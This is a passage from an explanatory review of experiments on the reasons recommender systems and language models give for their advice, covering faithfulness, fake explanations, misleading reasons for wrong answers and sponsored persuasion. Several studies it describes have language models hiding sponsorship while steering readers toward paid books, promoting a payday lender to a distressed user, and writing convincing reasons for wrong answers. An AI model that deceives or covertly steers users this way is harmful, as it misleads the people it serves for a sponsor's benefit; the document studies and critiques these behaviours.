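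The groups that saw reasons then rated seven statements about the text. In the table, *p* is the p-value for differences between the three kinds of reason.

| Statement (shortened) | *p* | Which kinds differed |
|---|---|---|
| I understand why this film was recommended | 0.041 | History above taste types |
| I understand roughly how the system works | 0.027 | History above taste types |
| I can make an informed decision | 0.001 | Both combined below the other two |
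| It helps me tell whether I would like the film | 0.008 | Both combined below history |
| I am more likely to watch the film | 0.208 | None |
| I trust the system more to match my tastes | 0.078 | None |
| I am satisfied with the explanation | 0.001 | Both combined below the other two |

The first two rows show that readers found the history-based reasons more transparent than the ones based on the numbers the recommender had used, even though the history-based reasons don't describe the computation.

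How large was the difference? Manderlier and colleagues measured it with Cliff's delta. It takes every possible pair of one rating from each group and subtracts the share of pairs in which the second group's rating is higher from the share in which the first group's is:

delta = P(first higher) − P(second higher)

In an invented example, the history-based reason gets the higher rating in 40% of pairs, the other reason gets it in 30%, and the rest are ties. Delta is then 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. A delta of 1 would mean that every rating in the first group was higher than every rating in the second. All the differences in the experiment were negligible or small by statistical convention, and the median answer to every statement was 4 out of 5 in every group.

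The evidence for the transparency results is also weak. A strict correction for testing seven statements lowers the threshold for *p* from 0.05 to 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007, and neither of the first two rows has a *p* below that. The evidence that the combined reasons were rated poorly is stronger. Some readers of those texts couldn't see what the films had in common. One such text recommended *Django Unchained* for its action and drama, "much like in 'Saving Private Ryan'", and added that the film would also recall *The Silence of the Lambs* and *American History X*.

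The more serious problem is that no group read a description of how the recommender worked. The prompt based on the taste types barred the language model from mentioning them, and the prompt based on history ruled out any mention of an algorithm. The supposedly faithful reason for *Forrest Gump* was that it "blends an epic and emotional story" with history, deep characters and surprising twists, which could have come from an advertisement for the film. Many readers in this group complained that the texts were vague or could apply to any film or user.

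The researchers conclude that the most truthful explanations aren't always the ones users like best. That may be right, but their experiment doesn't test it, because it compares a vague blurb with one that names films the reader likes. A fairer test would have included an explanation that describes the computation in ordinary language, such as "Your ratings are closest to those of people who love epic dramas, and they rate this film highly."

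The history-based reasons seem to have given people a false sense of understanding. Readers tended to agree that they understood roughly how the system worked, even though the text they had read didn't explain it.

Knowing their own taste did make these readers critical. Some objected that the named films were barely relevant, or that the same few titles kept coming up (the system had only ten ratings per person). But these complaints were about whether a comparison was apt, not whether it influenced the recommendation.

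### Whether reasons change what people think of the film

All four groups at Mons, including people who were shown no reasons, also gave their opinion of each recommended film. Manderlier and colleagues found no significant difference in these opinions (*p* = 0.64), so on this evidence, a reason doesn't make people like a film more.

This was a weak test, though, because the recommendations came from a pool of 100 popular films, many of which participants had probably already seen. Two sentences from a language model are unlikely to change someone's opinion of a film they have watched, such as *Forrest Gump*. Most people also liked the films when they were given no reason, which left little room for improvement.

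Participants who saw a reason tended to agree that it made them more likely to watch the film, which the researchers take as a sign that reasons may increase willingness to watch. But the group without reasons couldn't answer that question, and people aren't always good judges of what influences them. The experiment also can't show whether having a reason raised trust, because it compared trust only between kinds of reason.

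Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, did ask these questions of people who had seen no reason. Their 759 American participants looked at a shortlist of films and ticked those they had watched. GPT-4 Turbo had generated recommendations from these films in advance, and participants rated only films they hadn't seen. One group received no reason. Another read a generic reason, which described only the recommended film, and the third read a contextualised reason, which linked it to films they had watched. Participants gave all their answers on a seven-point scale.

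| Average of answers about | No reason | Generic reason | Contextualised reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, trust and being able to give feedback | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Persuasiveness and satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Help in deciding | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

The generic reason did not improve the first three measures, and people who read it were less willing to watch the film than people who read no reason. This is hard to reconcile with the idea, from the experiments with placebic reasons, that giving any reason is enough. The contextualised reason did better than no reason on every measure.

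These comparisons treat the 2,740 ratings as if each came from a different person, although the average participant gave between three and four. Feng and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for some people rating more generously than others. In that model, the contextualised reason raised willingness to watch by 0.28 points, with a margin of error of about ±0.25. The generic reason lowered it by 0.23 points with the same margin, so the drop may be due to chance. The contextualised reason had its clearest effect on the first row of the table, adding 0.42 points (±0.2). Its effects on the second and third rows were no longer significant.

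Several interviewees said that the familiar titles had persuaded them. One trusted the text because it mentioned films she had seen and included "true things about the characters". This is a sensible way to check whether a reason is factual, but it can't establish that the reason is faithful, and a model that can accurately recall details of films will almost always pass.

In this experiment the named films did have some connection to the recommendation, because GPT-4 Turbo had received them when it generated the recommendation, though nobody ran a deletion test. The texts could still misrepresent the user. Participants had said only that they had watched these films, and the researchers noticed that the model tended to treat watching a film as liking it. They warn that people may lose trust in the system once they notice that it attributes tastes to them that they don't have.

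The two kinds of reason also seem to have differed in tone. In the published examples, the generic text for *Interstellar* compares the film to "a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness", and the one for *Ready Player One* mentions a grandmother's lasagne. The contextualised texts for the same films are enthusiastic but more sober. If these examples are typical, the jokes may have put people off the generic reasons. The prompts didn't ask for humour, so the model may have generated it to fill space when there was nothing to write about the user.

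Feng and colleagues also report that ratings rose with the number of films in the viewing history behind a recommendation, which they take as support for including more context in the text. But their analysis combines all the groups, including people who read generic reasons or none. A longer history may have led to better recommendations, or people who had seen more of the films may have been keener on films in general.

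The researchers excluded 642 of the 1,401 people who completed the survey, mostly to remove careless answers. Some exclusions depended on checks after people had read their texts. If one kind of text made people more likely to skim and fail the check, the remaining groups would no longer be quite comparable. A smaller repeat with 140 people and a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave broadly similar results, though not all of them were significant.

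### Two early studies

Earlier experiments with older models help explain when a personal reason makes a difference. In the ChatGPT study described above, Silva and colleagues gave 94 participants both personal and generic reasons. Overall, participants found the personal reasons no more helpful or convincing, but the result depended on whether they already knew the film. For familiar films, personal reasons were 0.28 points less convincing than generic ones on a five-point scale. For unfamiliar films, the statistical model shifts this difference by 0.50 points in favor of personal reasons, making them about 0.22 points more convincing than generic ones.

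This fits the later results fairly well. At Mons, where the films were popular, reasons made no detectable difference to people's opinions. Feng and colleagues asked only about films that participants hadn't seen, and personalized reasons made them more willing to watch. People who know little about a film have less to check the reasons against.

Silva and colleagues also suggest why the generic reasons did so well. When ChatGPT had chosen the film to suit the participant, even a plain description would mention things the participant liked, and so felt personal. Generic reasons also tended to sound like professional critics, which may have made them seem more authoritative.

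Feng and colleagues describe a second early study, in which Lubos and colleagues (2024) compared reasons written by a language model with template reasons. The 97 participants rated the language model's texts higher for trust and satisfaction, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the texts' richer context and fluency. It matters which of the two was responsible, because richer context might help people choose, whereas fluency makes even a bad recommendation sound better.

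### Seeing one reason or several

Users of a streaming service normally see only one reason for each film, so they can't compare an honest reason with an invented one. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested whether seeing only one reason makes misleading reasons harder to notice. Their task was writing headlines rather than recommending items, but the language model still made a suggestion and justified it.

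The 99 participants imagined that they were reporters with AI assistants. They read a short extract from an article, then eleven suggested headlines, one at a time. Most came from GPT-3.5, and one was the published headline. Some headlines had no explanation, and some had an ordinary one, which the model wrote when asked how it chose the headline. For others, the researchers told the model to give a completely fake explanation that differed from its actual logic. One version only claimed that the assistant had thought deeply and considered many possibilities, which is close to a placebic reason.

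Participants first rated each suggestion on whether it made sense, whether it was useful and whether they trusted the assistant. They then ranked small groups of the same suggestions by trustworthiness, and repeated both steps with a second article.

In the individual ratings, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to trust (*p* = 0.60), and all average scores were close to 4 out of 5. In the rankings, people placed the fake explanations below the ordinary ones, by margins that would almost never arise by chance. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people can identify misleading replies when they can compare them with others, but are poor at it when they see a reply on its own.

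But readers can't tell from a text alone how a model chose a headline, so they must have noticed something else wrong with the fake explanations. Some cited randomly chosen, unrelated articles to justify the headline, which a careful reader would find odd. A fake explanation that sounded reasonable might have ranked as high as an ordinary one. The researchers acknowledge that the ordinary explanations may not have been faithful either, since they relied on the model's own account of its reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that people ranked deliberately fake explanations lower, but not that they can recognise unfaithful reasons in general.

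The difference between the two methods may also partly explain the contrast between ratings and rankings. Suppose that 70% of people slightly prefer one explanation to another, but everyone would answer "somewhat agree" when asked whether they trust each assistant. The ratings would be identical, but the rankings would split 70 to 30. Ranking makes people state a preference even if it is too weak to affect what they do.

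Participants also ranked the fake explanations above the empty claim to have thought deeply. They trusted an explanation with false content more than one with no content, even when they could compare the two directly.

If the finding holds for recommendations, it helps explain why invented reasons did so well in the experiment by Wardatzky and colleagues. Each participant saw texts from only one prompt and never saw a true reason that might have raised doubts about the invented ones. Even so, ratings differed between groups, and participants rated the true path lower. People who see one kind of reason at a time evidently notice some differences between texts, such as the amount of detail, but perhaps not whether the details are true.

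### What the experiments measured

The table sets the studies side by side.

| Study | Design | Comparison | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wardatzky and colleagues | 216 people in five groups, judging recommendations for someone else | Texts with invented or real histories against the true path | Invented texts highest, true path lowest | True texts were much shorter, and every group saw a reason |
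| Manderlier and colleagues | 326 people in four groups, judging their own recommendations | Reasons from taste types, history or both, against none | History seemed slightly more transparent; no detectable effect on liking the film | The prompts ruled out any mention of the mechanism |
| Feng and colleagues | 759 people in three groups, judging films they hadn't seen | Generic and contextualised reasons against none | Only contextualised reasons raised trust-related ratings and willingness to watch | The two kinds of text may have differed in tone |
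| Sharma and colleagues | 99 people, each seeing every kind of text | Ordinary against deliberately fake explanations | Fake ones lower in rankings but not in ratings | Headlines, not recommendations |
| Silva and colleagues | 94 people, each seeing both kinds of reason | Personal against generic reasons | Personal ones more convincing only for unfamiliar films | An older model, and every film had a reason |
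| Lubos and colleagues | 97 people online | Language model against templates | Language model higher on trust and satisfaction | Fluency and detail changed together |
| Oshchepkov and Tommasel | No human participants | Four prompts against a template | Personal stories about merely popular items scored far above the truth | A language model did the scoring |

All the results from people in this table are opinions. Feng and colleagues measured willingness to watch with a survey question, though they call it a "behavioral outcome", and participants did not have to watch the film. The maths website, by contrast, recorded what pupils did next. In the Facebook experiment with music, stated willingness also predicted later enjoyment poorly.

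Only Silva and colleagues deliberately varied the quality of the recommendations, by mixing random films with ChatGPT's picks. Participants expected to enjoy the random films less, so the texts didn't make bad picks look as good as better ones. This is mildly reassuring, but people were often judging films they already knew, and the researchers didn't compare their expectations with what they thought after watching. Feng and colleagues drew the recommendations from the same collection whichever text people read, so the ratings can't show whether the added willingness to watch was misplaced.

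## Experiments in which the advice is wrong or steered

To test whether the reasons given for advice lead people to trust it when they shouldn't, researchers need to know how good the advice is. Some experiments therefore mix good and bad advice, and others use advice that serves a sponsor.

### Following good advice and bad advice

The basic measure compares how often people follow good and bad advice when it comes with a reason and when it doesn't. In this invented example, half the advice is good, and a decision is right if the person follows good advice or rejects bad advice.

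| | Follow good advice | Follow bad advice | Gap | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 60% |
| Reason A | 75% | 55% | 20 points | 60% |
| Reason B | 75% | 40% | 35 points | 67.5% |

Suppose reason A makes people more likely to follow advice but no better at telling good advice from bad, while reason B helps them tell the difference. In an experiment that used only good advice, the two reasons would look equally successful.

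Reason A can still change how well people do, depending on how much of the advice is good. If a reason raises both rates by the same amount *d*, and a share *g* of the advice is good, then

change in right decisions = *g* × *d* − (1 − *g*) × *d* = (2*g* − 1) × *d*

When the system is right 80% of the time, reason A raises the share of right decisions by 0.6 × 15 = 9 points, only because users follow the system more often and it is usually right. When the system is right 30% of the time, reason A lowers that share by 6 points.

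Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, applied this measure to factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Their 308 participants saw answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, half of them wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. (Wrong answers were popular even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong.)

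Participants couldn't tell from the explanations which answers were right. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justifications for correct answers 5.52 on average and those for wrong answers 5.51. About two thirds said they would ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer when it had no explanation, but only 28% said so when it had one.

Participants did respond to flaws they could see. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its figures put the share closer to half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that came with these explanations, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent, so a fluent model that avoids contradicting itself removes this warning sign.

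### Exam problems that readers couldn't solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who had little chance of checking the advice. They gave high-school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

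Participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the *reasoning trace*, the text that R1 generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The other two groups read reasons written afterwards. One read only reasons for the answer, and the other read reasons for and against it. "False trust" in the table is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, so someone who guessed would score about 50%.

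| Text shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

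Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided reasons persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only reasons on both sides help them tell the difference. False trust was highest in the group that saw no text, and the gap between trust in correct and wrong answers was as wide with the trace as with reasons for and against. The researchers attribute the high false trust in the no-text group to participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other groups had limited knowledge too.

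The groups were also too small to show whether one-sided reasons make people accept more wrong answers, though such reasons may well have that effect. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly 14 points, and wider once we allow for each person making several judgements. The largest difference from the group without text was 7.3 points.

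Its clearest finding is that in 83% of cases participants said the one-sided reasons helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those reasons. It received only the problem and the answer, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The trace at least came from the model that produced the answer. Manderlier and colleagues found a similar mismatch at Mons.

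Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of these answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Some may have called a trace unhelpful because they already doubted the answer, so we can't assume that finding it unhelpful made them more accurate.

### Unreliable predictions and scores that are too low

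The experiment by Sadeghi and colleagues, mentioned earlier, used a system that made unreliable predictions on a task whose results people could hardly assess. The 162 participants made their own predictions before seeing the system's. Those who also saw potentially misleading explanations switched to the system's prediction significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction, and they rated their trust higher.

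The extra reliance in the nutrition app and on the maths website might have been deserved, but here the system was unreliable. Reasons had no such effect in the Eurovision experiment, where people also answered first, perhaps because hearing the songs helped them form their own opinion. The experiment with misleading explanations compared them with no explanation at all, so any text might have increased reliance as much.

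Advice often comes as a score that people can partly accept. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people read the CVs of six job applicants and rated each applicant's suitability with the help of an algorithm's score. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also received an explanation of each score.

The researchers expected explanations to expose the errors, because readers could compare the basis for a score with the CV, notice a mismatch and trust the score less. Participants rated applicants further from the system's score when it was wrong, so they noticed something. But those who had read explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who hadn't, while explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate. This is worse than reason A, because explanations increased reliance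 mainly when relying on the score was harmful.

### Reasons for believing false headlines

In all these experiments, a reason accompanies a verdict, and the verdict may be persuasive by itself. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured the two effects separately. Its 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then told them whether the headline was true, sometimes wrongly, and they could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason from GPT-3, which had completed sentences such as "This is FALSE because...".

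A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points, about 30% of the total in each case. A recommendation is also a verdict, so some of the influence that people attribute to a written reason may come from the recommendation itself.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Some of this difference may come from how they measured change. Suppose someone rates a true headline 4. An honest explanation can raise the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. An explanation that contradicts what someone already believes can therefore change their rating more, even if it is no better written.

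Participants found explanations with faulty logic less credible, which fits the result for Theta's contradictions. But people who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less likely to be misled. GPT-3 is several generations old, and the researchers selected its better texts, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current models produce convincing reasons for false claims.

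### From facts to films

None of these experiments involved recommending films or products. Theta's questions, the exam problems and the headlines had correct answers, and Hunsicker and colleagues decided in advance how suitable each applicant truly was. By contrast, whether *The Martian* is a good recommendation depends on the user.

A model will generate arguments for whatever its prompt names. DeepSeek V3 did this for wrong exam answers, and a model can do the same for a film that doesn't suit the user.

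The size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to film recommendations. Users know their own taste, which is evidence the students lacked, and a film tip has less authority than a fact-check. The researchers also made about half the advice wrong, whereas a good recommender may be right far more often. If so, by the formula above, a reason that only makes people more compliant would do more good than harm, unless someone has an interest in making the advice worse.

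### Missing reasons and hidden ones

A language model that receives only a film's title and the user's favourites has to make up a reason for the recommendation because its input doesn't include the real one. A shopping assistant instructed to promote a certain product has part of the real reason in its input but leaves that part out of its explanation. Both might produce the same sentence, such as "You'll love this, since you enjoyed *Interstellar*."

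Removing the instruction about promotion from the assistant's instructions can show whether sponsorship influenced a recommendation. If the recommendation changes, the sponsorship was part of the real basis for it.

A service can also hide a commercial reason without involving the language model. Suppose it moves *The Martian* up the list because the studio has paid, then gives the model only the plot and the user's favourites to write an explanation from. The people who designed the prompt have made sure that the explanation can't mention the payment. For the user, the result is the same as if the model had been instructed to hide it, but better instructions wouldn't solve this problem because the model has no information about the payment.

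Hidden commercial reasons are likely to do more damage than invented ones. A model that invents reasons for every item supports good and bad recommendations alike, but a model following a sponsor's instruction always favors the sponsor's products and writes its most persuasive text for them, even though they might not deserve to be recommended.

### A biased recommender with simulated customers

*Exposing the Biased Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models in Explainable Recommender Systems* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5-turbo simulated the customers, with no human participants. Biased reasons led close to half of these simulated users to change their choice.

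The experiment used real purchase histories from Amazon, with each customer's last purchase removed. A language model biased towards one product, such as a particular shampoo or doll, wrote reasons for buying that product and for buying the one the customer had actually bought last. GPT-3.5-turbo read the history and both sets of reasons, then chose one of the two products. It picked the promoted product in 20% to 50% of cases, depending on the type of product and the model that wrote the reasons.

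"Change" overstates the result, because the simulated customers had made no earlier choice. Choosing at random between the two products would select the promoted one half the time. The researchers give no comparable figure for reasons from an unbiased model, so we can't tell how much the bias contributed.

As a check on the simulation, ten human volunteers rated how persuasive some of the texts were. GPT-3.5-turbo's ratings matched theirs only moderately, though better than those of five other models. On a three-point scale, it correctly identified an average of 50% of the texts in each category, compared with about 33% for guessing. The experiment shows that a biased model can write reasons that another language model rates as persuasive, but it doesn't show how many shoppers those reasons would persuade.

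### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) provide much better evidence in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search page and others chatted with one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The program randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

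The detection score in the table is the share of the books participants named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
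| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, they would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Neither putting these books first nor replacing the search page with a chat made much difference, but the model's text more than doubled the rate. The five models did not differ significantly from each other.

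When models described sponsored books, they linked them to the reader's tastes 65 percentage points more often than they did for other books. They were also 43 points more likely to make plausible claims about a book's reputation that nobody could verify from the catalogue, but only 3 points more likely to make claims that the catalogue contradicted. A service that checked the facts in each reason would therefore have caught very little of the steering.

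Much of the bias was in the text about the unsponsored books. The models were 55 percentage points more likely to add caveats to these books and 42 points more likely to describe them flatly and briefly. Conversations with more of these caveats were also more likely to end with a sponsored choice. This is a correlation, because the models decided what to write during each conversation. Judging each reason on its own can still miss the bias, because the reason for the sponsored book doesn't show that the model undersold the other four.

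When the models hid their persuasion, they toned down their language, and the share of sponsored choices fell by a third, from 61.2% to 40.7%. That was still well above the share with the search page, and only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias.

### Whether labels help

Salvi and colleagues found no significant effect of the warning and the labels, but their result doesn't rule one out. The difference was 5.7 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so labels could have reduced sponsored choices by as much as 12 points or not at all. The researchers also ran the version with labels a few weeks after the version without, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

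They suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored but didn't realise that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment in the UK, offers some support. Its chatbot argued for positions on public issues, and telling people that it was meant to persuade them reduced its influence. Disclosing a chatbot's purpose may work better than tagging a product, though people may also be more wary of persuasion about public issues than about books.

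### Whether steered choices are worse

The e-book experiment shows that sponsors can steer people, but not that people ended up with worse books. Each sponsored book was a random pick from the five closest matches to a request, so on average it suited the reader as well as the other four did. A real sponsor might pay to promote something that suits the reader less.

Participants could also swap their book for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion created real conviction. Another reading is that most participants didn't care much which book they got, since about two thirds preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. People who are nearly indifferent are easy to steer, and they lose little by it.

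After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, compared with about 1 point in the search group. Some participants had evidently trusted the chatbot to be impartial, and that trust was misplaced even if the book was fine.

Other tests use products that are plainly worse. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues in which most leading language models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much after their instructions hinted at a sponsorship. In the paper's partial replication, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. Ten openly available models recommended the sponsored option 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison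 table. No people took part, so these tests measure how often models give bad advice, not how often people follow it.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) does separate good sponsored products from bad ones, although its shoppers are simulated too. In 40 cases, a shopping assistant asked a question about the shopper's needs, and a language model then chose a product. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of them. After a neutral question, the model chose the sponsored product only in those 16 cases. After a question designed to favour the sponsor, it chose the sponsored product in the same 16 cases and in 12 of the 24 where another product was better.

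In the first table's terms, acceptance of good advice stayed at 100% while acceptance of bad advice rose from 0% to 50%. The steering happened before the assistant recommended anything. If the assistant asks only about battery life because the sponsored phone has a good battery, it can later write "because you told us battery life matters". That reason would be factual and would pass a deletion test on the shopper's answer.

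## Evidence from services in use

Some services have shown written reasons to people who were choosing for themselves and, in online shops, spending their own money. The services log what these people do next, such as whether they click, play a song or put a product in the basket, so the logs are evidence about reliance rather than trust.

### A pop-up panel on JD.com

The best-documented test took place on JD.com, a large Chinese online shop, although JD.com didn't run it. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2014) built a recommender, described in *Explicit factor models for explainable recommendation based on phrase-level sentiment analysis*, and showed its results through a plug-in for the Sogou web browser. When a shopper looked at electronics on JD.com, a pop-up panel showed four recommended products. Moving the mouse over a product displayed the reason for recommending it. *Explainable Recommendation*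 (2017), a thesis in Chinese that covers the same work, gives the figures.

The recommender analyses customers' reviews to estimate two things: how much each user cares about a feature such as price, and how well each product does on it. It then combines these estimates for the *k* features the user cares about most:

score = 0.85 × (sum of care × quality over those features) / (5*k*) + 0.15 × predicted rating

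The weights of 0.85 and 0.15 gave the best rankings in tests on past restaurant reviews. The reason given for a recommendation comes from a template: "You may be interested in [feature], and this product does well on [feature]."

This ties the reason to numbers that the recommender uses. Among the features the user cares about, the template names the one on which the product rates highest, which isn't necessarily the one that counted most. In an invented example, a shopper's care for price is 5 and for screen quality 2, and a phone rates 4 on price and 4.5 on its screen. Price adds 5 × 4 = 20 to the sum and the screen adds 2 × 4.5 = 9, but the template names the screen. The predicted rating also depends partly on hidden factors, which no template could mention because they have no names.

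The test included only shoppers who had written ten or more reviews, split at random into three groups. The table covers the 944 products that appeared in all three groups.

| What the shopper saw | Viewings | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised reason and word cloud | 15,933 | 691 | 4.34% |
| "Others also viewed" | 11,483 | 370 | 3.22% |
| No reason | 17,265 | 552 | 3.20% |

Personalised reasons raised the click rate by about a third, or one extra click for every 88 viewings. The difference from each of the other groups was significant (*p* = 0.033 and 0.041). The generic line had no visible effect. The margin of error for that estimate is about 0.4 points either way, so a small effect is possible, but there is no sign of the extra acceptance that a placebic reason seemed to produce on the maths website.

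The personalised group was also the only one to see the word cloud, which showed what reviewers had praised and criticised about the product, with more frequent comments in larger type. This summary may have led to some of the extra clicks, and it would have been just as informative without the sentence about the shopper's interests.

The thesis also counts only viewings in which the shopper moved the mouse over a recommendation. This excludes people who never noticed the reasons, but shoppers who had once found a reason useful may have been more likely to look for another. If so, the groups of shoppers being compared are no longer quite comparable.

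### Reasons not to buy

The same panel also showed a verdict, which could be negative, on the product the shopper was already looking at. One group saw the verdict with a reason, such as the product's poor performance on a feature they cared about, while the other saw only the verdict. The shop's security kept the plug-in from recording completed payments, so the thesis instead reports how often shoppers put the product in their basket.

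| Verdict on the product | Added to basket, with reason | Added to basket, no reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Not recommended | 2.5% | 16.4% |
| All products | 6.4% | 5.1% |

These effects are much larger than the effect on clicks. Reasons nearly doubled the rate for recommended products and cut the rate for the others by more than four fifths. The thesis presents this as a success because shoppers who saw reasons followed the advice more often. The published abstract describes this as an influence on "purchasing behavior", though adding a product to a basket is only a step towards buying it.

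Oddly, though, the last column shows that shoppers given no reasons were over four times as likely to add a product the system advised against as one it recommended. Perhaps people who looked closely at those products had already decided to buy them, or perhaps the advice was bad and the reasons led shoppers to reject products that would have suited them. The test had no independent measure of which products suited whom, so it can't establish whether the advice that shoppers started to follow when given reasons was good.

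It does suggest that people will accept a reason not to buy. Most of the language-model prompts described earlier are requests for reasons in favour only, and the shops that use them have little incentive to request any others.

### Spotify's shelves

Spotify's home page arranges music in rows called shelves, each with a short explanation of its recommendations. *Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (McInerney, Lacker and colleagues, 2018) describes a system called Bart that learns which items and explanations to show each user. Bart logs the item, the shelf, the circumstances and whether the user streamed the item, and uses these logs to predict whether a user will stream an item shown with a particular explanation. The circumstances can include the user's region, age group and recent listening, and the time of day.

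A system that always showed the pairing with the best prediction would never learn about the rest. Bart therefore uses a *bandit*, a method that usually shows what it expects to work best but sometimes tries something else. In the simplest version that the researchers describe, the chance of showing the best of *n* candidates is

(1 − ε) + ε/*n*

and each other candidate has a chance of ε/*n*. If ε is 0.1 and there are 50 candidates, the best one appears 90.2% of the time. In the other 9.8% of cases the item is there because of a random draw, as at Mons, and the text above it is unlikely to mention this.

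In this design, a user may see an album partly because Bart predicts that it will do well under a certain heading, so the heading is part of the real reason for the recommendation. But it can still describe that reason badly. Suppose an album fits two shelves, one for music like the user's recent listening and one for music popular in their city. Both descriptions are factual, and Bart will favour whichever is more likely to get the album played. If the user's age group did most to raise the prediction, neither heading accurately describes why the album was recommended.

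Spotify's patent on the method, *Personalizing explainable recommendations with bandits*, describes the system as predicting "satisfaction", and gives click rates and the probability of consumption as examples. The researchers are more careful and ask, in their list of limitations, whether the reward the system maximises approximates user satisfaction at all. People play songs they turn out to dislike, and an exaggerated heading would lead them to do so more often.

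### One-line reasons from a language model

Spotify has since used language models to write reasons for individual recommendations. According to *Contextualized Recommendations*, a set of notes on the company's account, users previously had little more than the cover art to help them decide whether to try new music, so Spotify wanted to add a short line of text. As at Mons, a conventional recommender picks the item first, and the language model then writes why it is relevant to the user. The reason can therefore be faithful only if the recommender passes on what determined the item's score.

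Meta, which makes the Llama models that Spotify used, reports that training Llama further on Spotify's material improved its performance by up to 14%. ZenML, a software company that collects such case studies, specifies that this figure refers to Spotify's own tasks. Meta also reports that expert editors give continuing feedback on the texts. Editors can catch the wrong tone or a false statement about a band, but they can't catch an unfaithful reason.

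ZenML also gives the most striking figure, "up to 4x higher user engagement" for recommendations with explanations. "Up to" means that this is the best case, not the average. The claim would be true even if reasons quadrupled clicks on one little-known kind of music and raised them by only 5% on everything else. A fourfold increase can also be small in absolute terms, since a rise from 0.5% to 2% adds only three clicks for every 200 recommendations. At JD.com, where the counts are public, the ratio was less than 1.4. Without the number of users, the comparison group or the average effect, the Spotify figure is weak evidence that reasons can increase clicks, and it doesn't show how much they usually do.

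### Reports from other companies

Companies have published less about the reasons shown on other large services. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration*, mention that Amazon and Instagram now show users short reasons for recommendations. They add that most existing systems attach the reason after choosing what to recommend, but they cite a research paper for this, not an account from either company. It's reasonable to suspect that many of these reasons are justifications, but we can't tell from this how Amazon or Instagram produces them.

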